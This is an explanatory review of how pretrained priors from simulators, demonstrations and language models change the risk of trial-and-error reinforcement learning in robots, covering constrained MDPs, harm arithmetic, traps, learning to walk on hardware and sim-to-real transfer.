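# How pretrained priors change the risk of trial-and-error learning in embodied agents

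## Exploration, prior knowledge and how risk is counted

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that were rewarded. An embodied agent is a machine with a body, such as a robot arm or a self-driving car, so its errors can include dropping things, falling over or hitting someone. In tabula rasa learning, the agent starts with random behaviour and has learned nothing beforehand about the task or the world. Most robots now start from a prior instead, which is anything learned before the trials that shapes what the agent does or expects. These priors come mainly from simulators, human demonstrations and language models.

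An accurate prior helps a robot avoid many mistakes, but a wrong one can lead to mistakes that a robot starting with random actions would be unlikely to make. A robot that already moves well can also do more damage when it errs. Whether pretraining makes trial-and-error learning safer depends on how these effects balance, and distinguishing them requires some terminology and a little arithmetic.

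### Learning to open a door

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Foundation Priors*, gave a robot arm an hour to learn to open a door. At each step the arm receives an observation, here images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, and responds with an action, a small movement of the gripper. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and it often outputs probabilities for many possible actions instead of a single action. An episode, or trial, is one attempt, lasting from the starting position until the door is open or time runs out. In the simplest scheme, the arm then receives a reward of 1 if the door is open and 0 otherwise.

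A single reward at the end of an attempt does not identify which of the many movements led to it, so most methods also learn a value estimate, a prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines value as the expected sum of future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away, so quicker solutions score higher. Once the estimate is accurate, it is higher when the gripper is near the door handle than when it is in mid-air, which gives the robot guidance long before the door opens.

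At first the value estimate holds no information. The robot fills it in by exploring, which means taking actions with uncertain outcomes in order to learn from them. OpenAI introduced *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for studying safety during learning, with the example of a factory arm that begins training by flailing at random and could hit people working nearby. A fence would protect those workers, but it can't be used when the robot's job is to move among people. The robot can't stop exploring either, because an arm that never varies its grip never finds out that another grip would have held. Yet *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that unguided exploration ends in disaster in dangerous enough environments.

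### Keeping harm apart from reward

The obvious way to discourage accidents is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each one, but the right penalty is hard to choose. OpenAI gives the example of a car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable despite the fines. Ray, Achiam and Amodei explain in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training starts. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe policy, and one that is too large may keep the agent from learning anything. Even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy doesn't limit how many accidents happen during training.

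The usual remedy is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman introduced in 1999. It keeps two accounts. One adds up reward. The other adds up a safety cost, a number charged for harmful events, often simply 1 for each step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The task, as Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, state it, is to find the policy π that

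maximises R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where R(π) is the expected total reward, C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the safety budget.

The designer now picks an acceptable collision rate and leaves the size of the penalty to the algorithm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, by Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), describes the common procedure. The agent trains on reward minus λ times cost, where λ sets the size of the penalty. During training, the algorithm raises λ in proportion to C(π) − d when the policy's cost, C(π), exceeds the limit, d, and lowers λ when the cost is below the limit. Ray and colleagues tried this on 18 simulated tasks with agents that all learned from scratch. Compared with the same algorithm when it ignored cost, the version with an adjustable penalty ended with 2.6% of the cost above the limit and 24% of the reward.

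Because C(π) is an average, a policy can stay within the budget and still commit some violations. Some limits, however, have to hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot's motor torque, which can damage the hardware irreversibly if it exceeds the maximum even once. Engineers often enforce such limits with a separate filter that corrects actions before they reach the motors.

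### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

A policy can meet its cost limit at the end of training after exceeding it for weeks. This does no harm in a simulator, but on a physical robot, accidents during training are as real as later ones. Wendl and colleagues therefore tolerate poor performance during learning but require the cost limit to hold in every episode.

Mathematical guarantees often cover less than that. Suppose a robot is allowed one hard contact per episode, and it makes two in every odd-numbered episode and none in the others. It stays within the budget on average but exceeds it in half the episodes. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out that all the bounds then known for the leading family of algorithms allowed this kind of cancelling, and so guaranteed safety only for the final policy. They then proved the first bound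 for that family that doesn't allow cancelling.

Measurement has a similar gap. Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the final policy's reward, its compliance with the budget, and the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. They acknowledged that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object to summing costs, because a sum treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. They compare two simulated paths with similar total cost, one that stays in the forbidden zone for 8 steps in a row and one that never stays for more than 3. They propose tracking the longest unbroken stretch in the zone. This is a fair proxy for severity when a robot lingers somewhere too hot, but a poor one for collisions, where the worst impact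 may last a single step.

### What a prior can be

Prior knowledge can enter this scheme at several points. Ye and colleagues compare the robot to a baby with a new toy that lights up at the press of a button. After watching an adult use it, the baby can already tell what to do next, whether it is getting closer to the goal and whether it has succeeded. The robot's corresponding priors are a policy, a value estimate and a way to judge success.

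GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes images as well as text, wrote the prior policy for the door as a short program of ready-made movements, such as moving to a point and grasping. On its own, the program opened the door in 1 of 10 tests; it tended to pull without having grasped the handle. The robot then practised, with a training term that kept its policy close to the program's actions, and after 75 attempts it succeeded in 9 of 10 tests. Across all five tasks, the robot averaged 86% after practice, while an agent that started from random behaviour with a hand-designed reward succeeded in none of its tests. These percentages are coarse because each task had only ten tests.

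The value estimate came from a model trained on large collections of video, which compares the current camera image with a picture of the goal. When the estimate rose from one step to the next, the robot received a small bonus. Bonuses of this form (the new estimate times the discount factor, minus the old estimate) leave the best policy unchanged, so a faulty value estimate can misdirect exploration but doesn't change what counts as success. GPT-4V also classified each attempt as a success or failure from the last image, and errors here do change what counts as success, because each false positive rewards the robot for failing. In a check of 20 attempts per task, GPT-4V made no errors except in watering plants, where its false-positive rate was 25%.

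A world model, which predicts what will happen after an action, is another kind of prior. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) covers its use in training policies, planning and evaluation, and argues that good prediction matters in robotics only as far as it is useful for action. A world model could make learning safer because the robot can make some of its mistakes inside the model. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), a video-generating model predicts the consequences of each action and a vision-language model, trained on images and text, supplies the reward, so both the simulated world and the reward come from priors. Wendl and colleagues treat the model as a range, given by a simulator's prediction plus or minus a bound on how far reality may differ. They require a starting policy that stays within the safety budget under every version of the world in that range.

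Language models can also supply a plan in words, such as "pick up the can, carry it to the pot, tilt it", while the robot learns the movements by trial and error. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts the roles of these models into actor, planner and reward, which correspond to policy, plan and judge. A plan can be wrong even when the robot carries out every movement correctly.

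A prior's form is separate from its source. Practice in simulation mostly yields policies, although the simulator is also a model of the world. Human demonstrations yield policies and sometimes value estimates. Language models yield plans, judgements and occasionally policies written as code, as in the door example.

### The arithmetic of harm

The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3* text, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A learning robot repeats its task many times, so the number of trials belongs in the calculation too:

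expected harm = number of trials × chance of failure per trial × severity of a failure.

A prior can make failures rarer without reducing expected harm. In an example with invented numbers, a robot that starts from nothing needs 2,000 trials, fails in 10% of them, and does 1 unit of damage per failure, such as a scuffed gripper. Its expected harm is 2,000 × 0.10 × 1 = 200. A robot with a prior needs only 200 trials and fails in 5% of them, but it moves fast and carries real loads, so each failure does 20 units of damage. Its expected harm is 200 × 0.05 × 20 = 200, the same as the first robot's, although its expected number of failures is 10 instead of 200. The higher severity is plausible because a robot that can lift a full kettle may drop it, while an arm moving at random seldom gets as far as lifting one.

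The formula simplifies by using averages over the whole of training for its second and third factors, since the chance of failure normally falls as the robot learns and failures differ in kind. The result is also an average, so it doesn't show the spread that worries Eckel and colleagues. If the trials are independent, the standard deviation of total harm is about 13 units for the beginner and about 62 for the robot with the prior. Some researchers therefore also report conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes.

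The formula doesn't apply to fatal failures, because the first one ends the training and the remaining trials never happen. The relevant measure is then the chance of at least one fatal failure. If each trial independently has a 5% chance of a fatal failure, a robot survives 200 trials about once in 28,500 runs.

### Right, missing and wrong priors in a video game

People bring priors to everything they do, so they are convenient subjects for testing what happens when priors are removed. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a browser game with platforms, ladders, spikes, an enemy, a key and a door. Players had to fetch the key and reach the door, but they knew only that they should use the arrow keys and finish quickly. Touching the enemy, jumping on a spike or falling off the bottom reset the game, and the researchers counted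 each reset as a death. They then redrew or altered the game without changing its underlying structure, and gave each version to a different group of 120 people. The last column of the table shows average deaths divided by average minutes.

| Version | Minutes | Deaths | Deaths per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Meanings hidden: objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 2.6 |
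| Meanings reversed: spikes drawn as ice cream, the door as an enemy | 6.1 | 13.7 | 2.2 |
| Plain blocks lost among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 2.6 |
| Platforms and ladders disguised by background textures | 4.7 | 10.7 | 2.3 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 1.9 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 1.7 |
| All object priors masked | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |

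Hiding the meanings of objects and reversing them each made players take significantly longer and die significantly more often than in the original game (p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a hundred times). Dubey and colleagues report a significant difference between hidden and reversed meanings only in time (p < 0.05), so the difference in deaths, 11.1 with hidden meanings and 13.7 with reversed ones, may be due to chance. The experiment thus supports the claim that wrong meanings slow people down more than missing ones, but doesn't establish whether they also cause more deaths.

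Players took longer and died more often when the blocks were hidden among decoys than when only the objects' meanings were hidden (p < 0.01 for both). Disguising the platforms and ladders did about as much harm as hiding meanings, with no significant difference. No test is reported for the version with all object priors masked. So many players quit that version that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and a 30-minute limit cut off the slowest. The quitting and the time limit probably make its averages of 20 minutes and 40 deaths too low.

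The extra deaths came mainly from longer play, as the last column shows. Deaths rose twelvefold and playing time elevenfold from the original to the fully masked game, so deaths per minute hardly changed. In terms of the harm formula, the priors worked mainly by shortening exposure. They helped players know what to look for. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before trying the door, compared with 42 of 120 players when plain blocks replaced the objects.

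On a smaller version of the game, a curiosity-driven artificial agent with no such knowledge did about equally well with and without meaningful graphics, and slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike. Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-Guided Experience Replay*, repeated the manipulation on a learner that did have a prior. A vision-language model selected clips of the agent's past experience for extra practice, and the researchers changed only the pictures this model received. Swapping the objects' appearances, so that traps looked like goals, slowed learning significantly. So did replacing the objects with noise, which reduced the agent's performance to that of a standard method without the model.

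Good priors can also mislead. In another small game by Dubey and colleagues, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal, and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent moving at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much reward as the people did. The players never saw the evidence against their assumption, which is one way wrong priors persist.

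For robots, the severity of a failure also matters, but the experiment measures only how often players fail and how long they are exposed to danger. Every death in the game, whether from a spike or a fall, sets the player back a few seconds. Even with every prior intact, players died an average of 3.3 times on the way to the door. For a machine that breaks beyond repair, what matters is how soon the first failure comes, which average death counts do not show.

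People also behave differently when failure is penalized. Schulz, Huys and colleagues (2016), in *Better safe than sorry*, had 62 people search a grid for high scores. In half of the rounds, any score below 50 ended the round. In those rounds participants gave more weight to safety and stayed a little closer to their safe starting point, even though the largest possible bonus was one dollar. Players in the platform game had little reason to be cautious, so their death counts probably overstate how often people with the same knowledge would fail if each failure carried a large penalty.

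## Learning with no prior knowledge

Players of the platform game could recognise spikes as dangerous before touching one, but a robot that starts with no prior knowledge has no such warning. Its initial value estimates are arbitrary, so driving off a ledge may score no worse than driving along it. The estimate for driving off drops only after the robot has fallen and received a low reward or a safety cost. With further practice, the low value spreads back through the steps that led to the fall, until the robot turns away before it reaches the edge.

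A neural network applies what it learned in one situation to others that resemble it, so a single fall can teach a robot to avoid many ledges. The robot still has to fail before it learns to avoid a hazard unlike anything it has experienced. The designer could forbid ledges in advance, but that would give the robot prior knowledge.

Some failures also end the learning. A trap is a state, or a group of states, that the agent can't leave. A drone at the bottom of a lake is in a trap, and so is a robot that has broken its only arm. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses a two-action example from Marcus Hutter to show why an agent with no prior knowledge can't reliably avoid traps. In one world, action A brings a reward of 0 forever and action B a reward of 1 forever. In the other world, the rewards are swapped. The agent can't tell beforehand which world it is in.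 Whichever action it chooses, it loses m units of reward over m steps in one of the worlds, and nothing it learns afterwards can recover that loss. If it chooses by coin flip, its average loss is m/2 in each world.

### An agent that must try everything

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that traps don't exist. The usual assumption, called ergodicity, is that some policy can take the agent from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* and studied what happens to agents that are certain to learn well in the end.

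The guarantee in question is asymptotic optimality. Let h be everything the agent has done and observed so far, V*(h) the highest value that any policy could achieve from there, and V(π, h) the value that the agent's own policy π achieves. Values run from 0 to 1, where 1 means maximal reward forever. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

V*(h) − V(π, h) → 0 as time goes on,

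in every computable environment, which means every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired precision. The comparison starts from wherever the agent now is. An agent in a trap therefore meets the standard, since the best policy would do no better from there.

The theorem also assumes that in the true world no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. If the agent's destruction becomes inaccessible, then after some point the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself with even a small fixed probability. This does not limit a chess program, but a machine in the physical world that has no means of wrecking itself has probably lost most of its power to act. Cohen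 and colleagues therefore call such an agent incapacitated.

The proof considers any behaviour the agent might prefer to avoid in a recurring situation, such as driving into a wall at full speed. Suppose the agent hits the wall twice and never again. A second world could match the true one exactly until the third collision, then give maximal reward forever. That world is computable, so the guarantee must hold there too. But an agent that never hits the wall a third time observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second world, it passes up maximal reward every time it comes to the wall. Under the No Heaven assumption, its other activities earn less than that, so the gap between V* and V(π, h) never closes, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any finite number of collisions, so the agent must keep trying every behaviour in every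 recurring situation forever.

If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε > 0, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose gap from optimal performance closes only on average over time.

One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he could never settle the question, but he didn't think it likely and never tried, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

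Leike had already stated the dilemma in 2016, in a formulation credited to Toby Ord: the agent either ends up in a trap or fails to be asymptotically optimal. Any trap might contain hidden treasure, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to look inside all of them. Leike makes the point briefly while discussing what "optimal" should mean. The later paper adds the exact assumption, the proof and the possibility that the agent is incapacitated.

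It is debatable how much this matters for real robots. The theorem gives no time limit for the destruction, so a robot might finish its working life first. It also assumes extreme ignorance. No practical robot has a guarantee that covers every computable world, and an engineer who rules out a world where ramming walls brings endless reward has already supplied a prior. Cohen and colleagues defend the generality because the real world isn't a small set of fully visible states. A danger shown only in such settings might look like one that better AI will eliminate, as it may eliminate car crashes. The trade-off between avoiding danger and discovering better behaviour still applies to ordinary robots.

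### Ways out

The dilemma disappears if the world has no traps. Leike compares an agent that has behaved as badly as possible until time t with one that has behaved optimally, and calls the environment recoverable if the difference between the best values they can still achieve shrinks to zero as t grows. He proves that, with suitable discounting, an agent that becomes optimal on average in such an environment also has sublinear regret. Regret is the total reward lost relative to the best policy, and sublinear means that the average loss per step goes to zero. The two-action example is not recoverable, because the loss in value from a wrong first choice never shrinks.

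An agent can also avoid the risks of exploring by deferring to a mentor. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own initiative. It hands control to a mentor, more often when it expects to learn more from it. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of a handover goes to zero. The mentor can be mediocre at the task but must be safe, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery. The mentor acts, rather than only vetoing the agent's choices, because people can avoid dangerous actions without recognising them as dangerous.

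Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat the agent's payoff in each round as its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The overall chance is the product of these payoffs, so even small risks per round can make catastrophe likely over a long run. They show that, in general, an algorithm that doesn't constantly consult its mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, they give an algorithm whose rate of questions and regret both approach zero as the planned running time grows. The agent thus gets from its mentor, while learning, what it would otherwise have needed from a prior. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that total regret in ordinary problems may keep growing, provided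 it grows more slowly than time, but must shrink as the planned running time grows when it measures the added risk of catastrophe.

Finally, the agent can give up the guarantee. A Bayesian agent, which weighs possible worlds by how probable it thinks they are, may at some point stop exploring because the risk outweighs the likely gain. This seems reasonable to Cohen and colleagues, although such an agent may never find a better course of action.

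### Eleven thousand crashes

Roboticists who let robots learn on physical hardware have mostly made sure that the robot can recover from failure. *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta, 2017) is the clearest example. Its goal was to have a drone fly indoors using only its camera. Human pilots try not to hit obstacles, so recordings of good flying contain almost no examples of what to avoid. The researchers therefore programmed a hobby drone to take off, fly straight in a random direction until it hit something, return to its starting point and try another direction. It crashed 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments over about 40 hours of flight, or roughly once every 13 seconds.

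The drone's accelerometer recorded when each impact occurred. The researchers labelled camera images from the start of each flight as safe to fly forward and those from just before the impact as unsafe, then trained a network to tell them apart. In flight, the network classified the left part, the right part and the whole of the current image, and the drone steered towards whichever side looked safer. The researchers tested it on five flights in each of six environments, two of which it had seen in training. In all six, it flew farther before colliding than a system that estimated distances from the image. Beside a glass door, where distance estimates tend to fail, it averaged 27.9 metres, compared with 3.1 for that system. Human pilots who saw only the camera image outperformed the drone in every environment except two hallways.

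In the harm formula's terms, the number of trials was huge, nearly every trial failed, and the severity was close to zero. The drone's protective hull was cheap to replace, and Gandhi and colleagues call the cost of even a catastrophic failure negligible. But the experiment is only a partial example of learning from nothing. The network learned to classify images instead of learning from reward, and it started with weights that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

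### Learning to walk

Walking robots came closer to learning with no prior knowledge. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) trained Minitaur, a four-legged robot of about 7 kg, without a simulator or demonstrations. To their knowledge, nobody had used deep reinforcement learning to teach a four-legged robot to walk entirely on hardware before. The robot learned to walk at 0.32 metres per second in roughly two hours, over about 400 attempts of up to ten seconds each. A person had to put it back whenever it fell or ran out of room.

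In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) tried to remove the need for a person to intervene during training. They count hundreds of human interventions in a single run of the earlier system. Their Minitaur robot learned to walk forwards and backwards in the same session, and a scheduler always chose the direction towards the middle of the training area. On flat ground, two of three runs needed no manual resets, and the third needed two after the robot got stuck in a corner. On a soft mattress and on doormats full of crevices, where the training area was smaller, people still had to intervene 20 to 30 times.

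A manual reset takes human labour, but it isn't a measure of harm, because the robot could fall and get up again without anyone touching it. To reduce falls, Ha and colleagues limited the body's tilt to 15 degrees forwards or backwards and 30 degrees sideways, using an adjustable penalty λ of the kind used for safety budgets. In simulation, the robot fell about 40 times before it walked well with this constraint, and more than 100 times without it. A fixed penalty of the right size did even better, but finding that size takes many complete training runs, which is impractical on a physical robot.

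Two years later, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, cut the time needed to learn to walk to about 20 minutes on the A1, a four-legged robot with three motors per leg instead of Minitaur's two. It learned in all four runs on foam tiles, and also on a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a sloping trail. The gain came mainly from learning more from each step. The computer updated the value estimate 20 times for every action, and a form of normalisation kept so many updates from destabilising it. The practice needed to walk fell from 160,000 steps to 20,000 without a pretrained walking policy. Pretraining therefore isn't the only way to reduce a robot's exposure to failure, and a fair test of a prior should compare a learner that has it with an efficient learner that doesn't.

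The reward caused some of the early falls. Smith and colleagues at first rewarded forward speed measured relative to the robot's body. Falling onto its head counted as moving forward fast, so the robot learned to dive. They fixed this by measuring speed along the ground.

### Knowledge hidden in "from scratch"

The walking networks were tabula rasa learners as the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024) defines the term, but their designers had built a good deal of human knowledge into the rest of each robot.

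Joint limits are the clearest example. Smith and colleagues let each joint move only within a narrow band around a standing pose. In simulation, the agent made no progress without this restriction. The choice of pose also mattered, and after early trials on the real robot they switched to one that led to fewer failures. The restriction removes most of the ways a four-legged robot can throw itself over, and choosing it requires knowing roughly what walking looks like.

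Engineers also filter the motor commands. Random exploration makes a robot jerk, which wears out motors and gearboxes, so Ha and colleagues smoothed out any change faster than five cycles per second. Haarnoja and colleagues smoothed the commands during the first 50 attempts and set the motors to respond gently, so that a leg would yield when it hit something. Their reward also penalised leaning sideways and folding the front legs under the body, which they knew were common ways of failing. But in simulation, Smith and colleagues found that smoothing slowed learning, because the result of a command then depends on earlier commands as well.

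Getting up after a fall is a separate skill from walking. Ha's robot used a stand-up routine that engineers had written by hand. Smith's robot used a policy trained in an earlier project, so it could already stand up when it began learning to walk.

| Study | Robot | Practice time | Knowledge supplied in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haarnoja and colleagues | Minitaur, 7 kg | 2 hours | Gentle motors, smoothed early actions, penalties for known failure poses |
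| Ha and colleagues | Minitaur, 7 kg | 1.5 hours for two directions | Stand-up routine, command filter, tilt limits, overhead cable rig |
| Smith and colleagues | A1 | 20 minutes | Narrow joint range, chosen starting pose, pretrained get-up policy, foam tiles and protective shell |

Such knowledge doesn't always reduce failures. Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025), in *Gait in Eight*, taught a 12 kg four-legged robot to walk forwards with about eight minutes of practice, not counting interruptions. They compared a policy that set the joint positions directly with one that only adjusted a ready-made trot. In simulation, the robot never fell while training with the trot. The real robot fell 38 times indoors and 39 times outdoors with the trot, compared with 15 and 19 times without it. The trot kept moving the joints close to their limits, which triggered safety stops that made the robot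 fall. The lowest count, six falls, came from a run in which the robot was meant to learn to walk in any direction but learned to stand still. Each count comes from a single run, so the exact numbers mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between no falls in simulation and almost 40 on the real robot.

### Machines and tasks that can't afford it

Small four-legged robots are unusually unlikely to be damaged by a fall, because the energy released is proportional to mass times height. A 7 kg robot whose body drops 20 centimetres releases about 14 joules. A 70 kg humanoid whose body drops a metre releases about 690 joules, 50 times as much. Haarnoja and colleagues wrote that their system would need a safety layer before it could train bigger four-legged robots such as ANYmal.

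For two-legged robots, *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) calls training directly on hardware prohibitively expensive and unsafe. It estimates that such training would require tens of millions of interactions, or months of continuous operation, and would involve mechanical wear, a growing likelihood of catastrophic failure and constant human supervision. The number of interactions depends heavily on the algorithm, since Smith's robot needed only 20,000 steps, but that robot had four legs and a low body. A more efficient algorithm would reduce the number of falls but not their severity.

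A machine's weight alone doesn't rule out learning from scratch. In *Precision at Speed* (Canales, Nan and colleagues, 2026), an 11.5-ton hydraulic excavator learned to control its own arm without demonstrations or simulated practice. It spent the first two minutes moving the arm with random wave-like commands, and used the data to train a world model of its joints. It then used the model to plan each movement, and retrained the model after every ten movements. After 20 minutes of practice, the arm's average distance from its intended path was 0.9 to 1.4 centimetres, depending on what the reward emphasised. After 40 minutes, it was under a centimetre with every version of the reward.

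The excavator could learn this way because its mistakes had almost no consequences. A software barrier blocked commands that would push a joint past its limits. The commands started at half strength and rose to full over several rounds, and the arm moved only through empty air. Even after 20 minutes, the version with the most freedom to go fast strayed up to 15.5 centimetres from its path. An error that size is harmless in an open yard but could be disastrous next to a gas pipe or a person. Canales and colleagues leave digging, obstacle avoidance and explicit safety constraints to future work.

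When a robot learns from scratch by trial and error, both the robot and its surroundings have to tolerate failure. A drone can hit walls and chairs thousands of times, but nobody would let it collect the same data by hitting people. Failures while driving in traffic, operating on a patient or handling hot liquids near a child can injure people in ways that can't be undone, however tough the robot is.

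Some researchers still train robots from scratch on hardware in 2026, but they are a minority, at least in work on walking. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, nearly all modern research on walking robots trains the policy in simulation first. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, also describe simulators as the common choice. Bohlinger and colleagues, who train on hardware themselves, attribute the field's best-known feats, such as parkour and backflips, to training on thousands of simulated robots at once.

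## Policies that practise in simulation first

A robot can make most of its mistakes in a physics simulator, where they do no damage. It then needs fewer physical trials and starts them with a policy that already works in the simulator. The remaining harm depends on how well that policy works despite the differences between the simulator and the physical world, and on how further learning changes it.

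### From simulator to robot

The procedure starts with many simulated copies of the robot practising in parallel. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LIFT, a method that trained a walking policy for the Booster T1 humanoid robot in under an hour on one graphics card, using about 1,000 simulated copies at once. At 50 actions per second each, 1,000 copies collect ten million actions in a little over three minutes of simulated time, while one physical robot would need about 56 hours without a pause.

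A simulator also supplies exact information that a physical robot lacks, such as its true speed over the ground. Engineers can make the task harder in stages and rehearse rare dangers, such as a hard shove, as often as they like. They can even use falls as training. For *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (2021), researchers repeatedly dropped a simulated four-legged robot from about half a metre, at random angles, and rewarded it for rolling the right way up. The resulting policy got the physical robot back on its feet on every terrain they tried, without further training.

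If every copy had identical physics, the policy could come to depend on one exact amount of friction that no real floor has. Engineers therefore vary the physics from copy to copy, a technique called domain randomization. Let μ stand for the properties they vary, such as mass, friction and the strength of random pushes. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

the average over μ of R(π, μ),

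where R(π, μ) is the expected reward in a simulator with properties μ. The hope is that the physical robot behaves like one more copy from the same range. The range is hard to choose. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, warn that a poor choice yields policies that either fail on the real robot or are too conservative to perform well. And because training maximises an average, a policy can score well while failing on a few of the simulated robots, which may be the ones that most resemble the real one.

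Engineers then copy the policy onto the robot, often without any changes, which they call zero-shot transfer. Huang and colleagues' T1 walked on grass, mud and slopes this way. If the robot does badly, they can correct the simulator and train again. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) treats this cycle as normal practice and aims to make each round of training short. Every round involves some failures on hardware, but the engineers learn from them rather than the robot. *Grow Your Limits* (2023) objects that most policies trained in simulation cannot learn from their own failures in the real world. Fine-tuning, the optional last step, makes this possible by letting the robot continue to learn by trial and error on the physical task.

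### What the simulator gets wrong

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a simulator behaves and how the physical world behaves. The equation of motion that Huang and colleagues use shows where much of it comes from:

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) = Bτ + JᵀF + τ_d.

Here q is the robot's position and pose, q̇ its velocity and q̈ its acceleration. The left side covers inertia (M), the forces from moving and turning (C), and gravity (G). The right side covers the motor torques τ, the contact forces F from the ground or an object, and losses τ_d, such as friction in the joints. B and J convert motor torques and contact forces into their effects on the whole body. Engineers can calculate M, C, G and B in advance from the robot's shape and weight. The contact forces and losses are the main unknowns, so a simulator is least reliable when a foot lands or a gripper closes.

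Real motors also follow commands late and imperfectly, and sensors add errors. At 50 control steps per second, a delay of one step lasts 20 milliseconds, so a robot moving at 3 metres per second travels 6 centimetres before it reacts.

*Sim-to-Real Learning for Bipedal Locomotion Under Unsensed Dynamic Loads* (2022) shows how these errors add up in a two-legged robot carrying loads that it had no sensors to measure. The researchers raised its speed until it fell or could go no faster.

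| Load | Top speed in simulation (m/s) | Top speed on hardware (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Box on a tray | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Carried pole | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The simulator predicted the wrong order of difficulty as well as the wrong speeds. The pole was easier to carry than the box in simulation but harder on hardware.

Even a good policy trained in simulation can make failures more severe. At its top speed without a load, this robot moved about nine times as fast as Minitaur did after two hours of learning from scratch, so it carried almost 90 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram.

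Training can make the gap worse, since it doesn't discourage movements that work only because of an error in the simulator. If simulated feet grip the floor too well, a robot that leans hard into a turn earns reward in simulation but slips on a real floor. *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about planners, which search a learned model for the highest-scoring actions and exploit its errors where it had little training data.

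Some of the resulting failures are harmless. In *HuGo* (2026), a language model wrote a policy as code for walking to a button and pressing it. The policy succeeded in 90% of simulated attempts but only 20% of attempts on the physical humanoid, which got to the button but did not reach far enough to press it. After the language model analysed real attempts and revised the code, success returned to 90%, with ten trials per version. The same drop in performance would be far more harmful in a task where failing means falling over.

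### A small correction to a frozen policy

Fine-tuning on hardware can close the gap between simulation and reality, but it requires trial and error on a robot that can break. *SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026) limits this risk by allowing only a small change to the policy learned in simulation and by adding a separate, cautious recovery policy that takes over when failure looks likely.

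The small change uses low-rank adaptation, a technique from language models. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input x by a table of weights, W₀. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight. SLowRL freezes W₀ and adds a correction, so that the layer calculates

h = W₀x + BAx.

In the smallest version, rank 1, A reduces the input to a single number and B uses that number to shift the layer's output along one fixed direction. The size and sign of the shift can vary with the input. A layer with 256 inputs and 128 outputs has 32,768 weights, and its rank-1 correction has 384. B starts at zero, so the robot begins with exactly the policy it learned in simulation.

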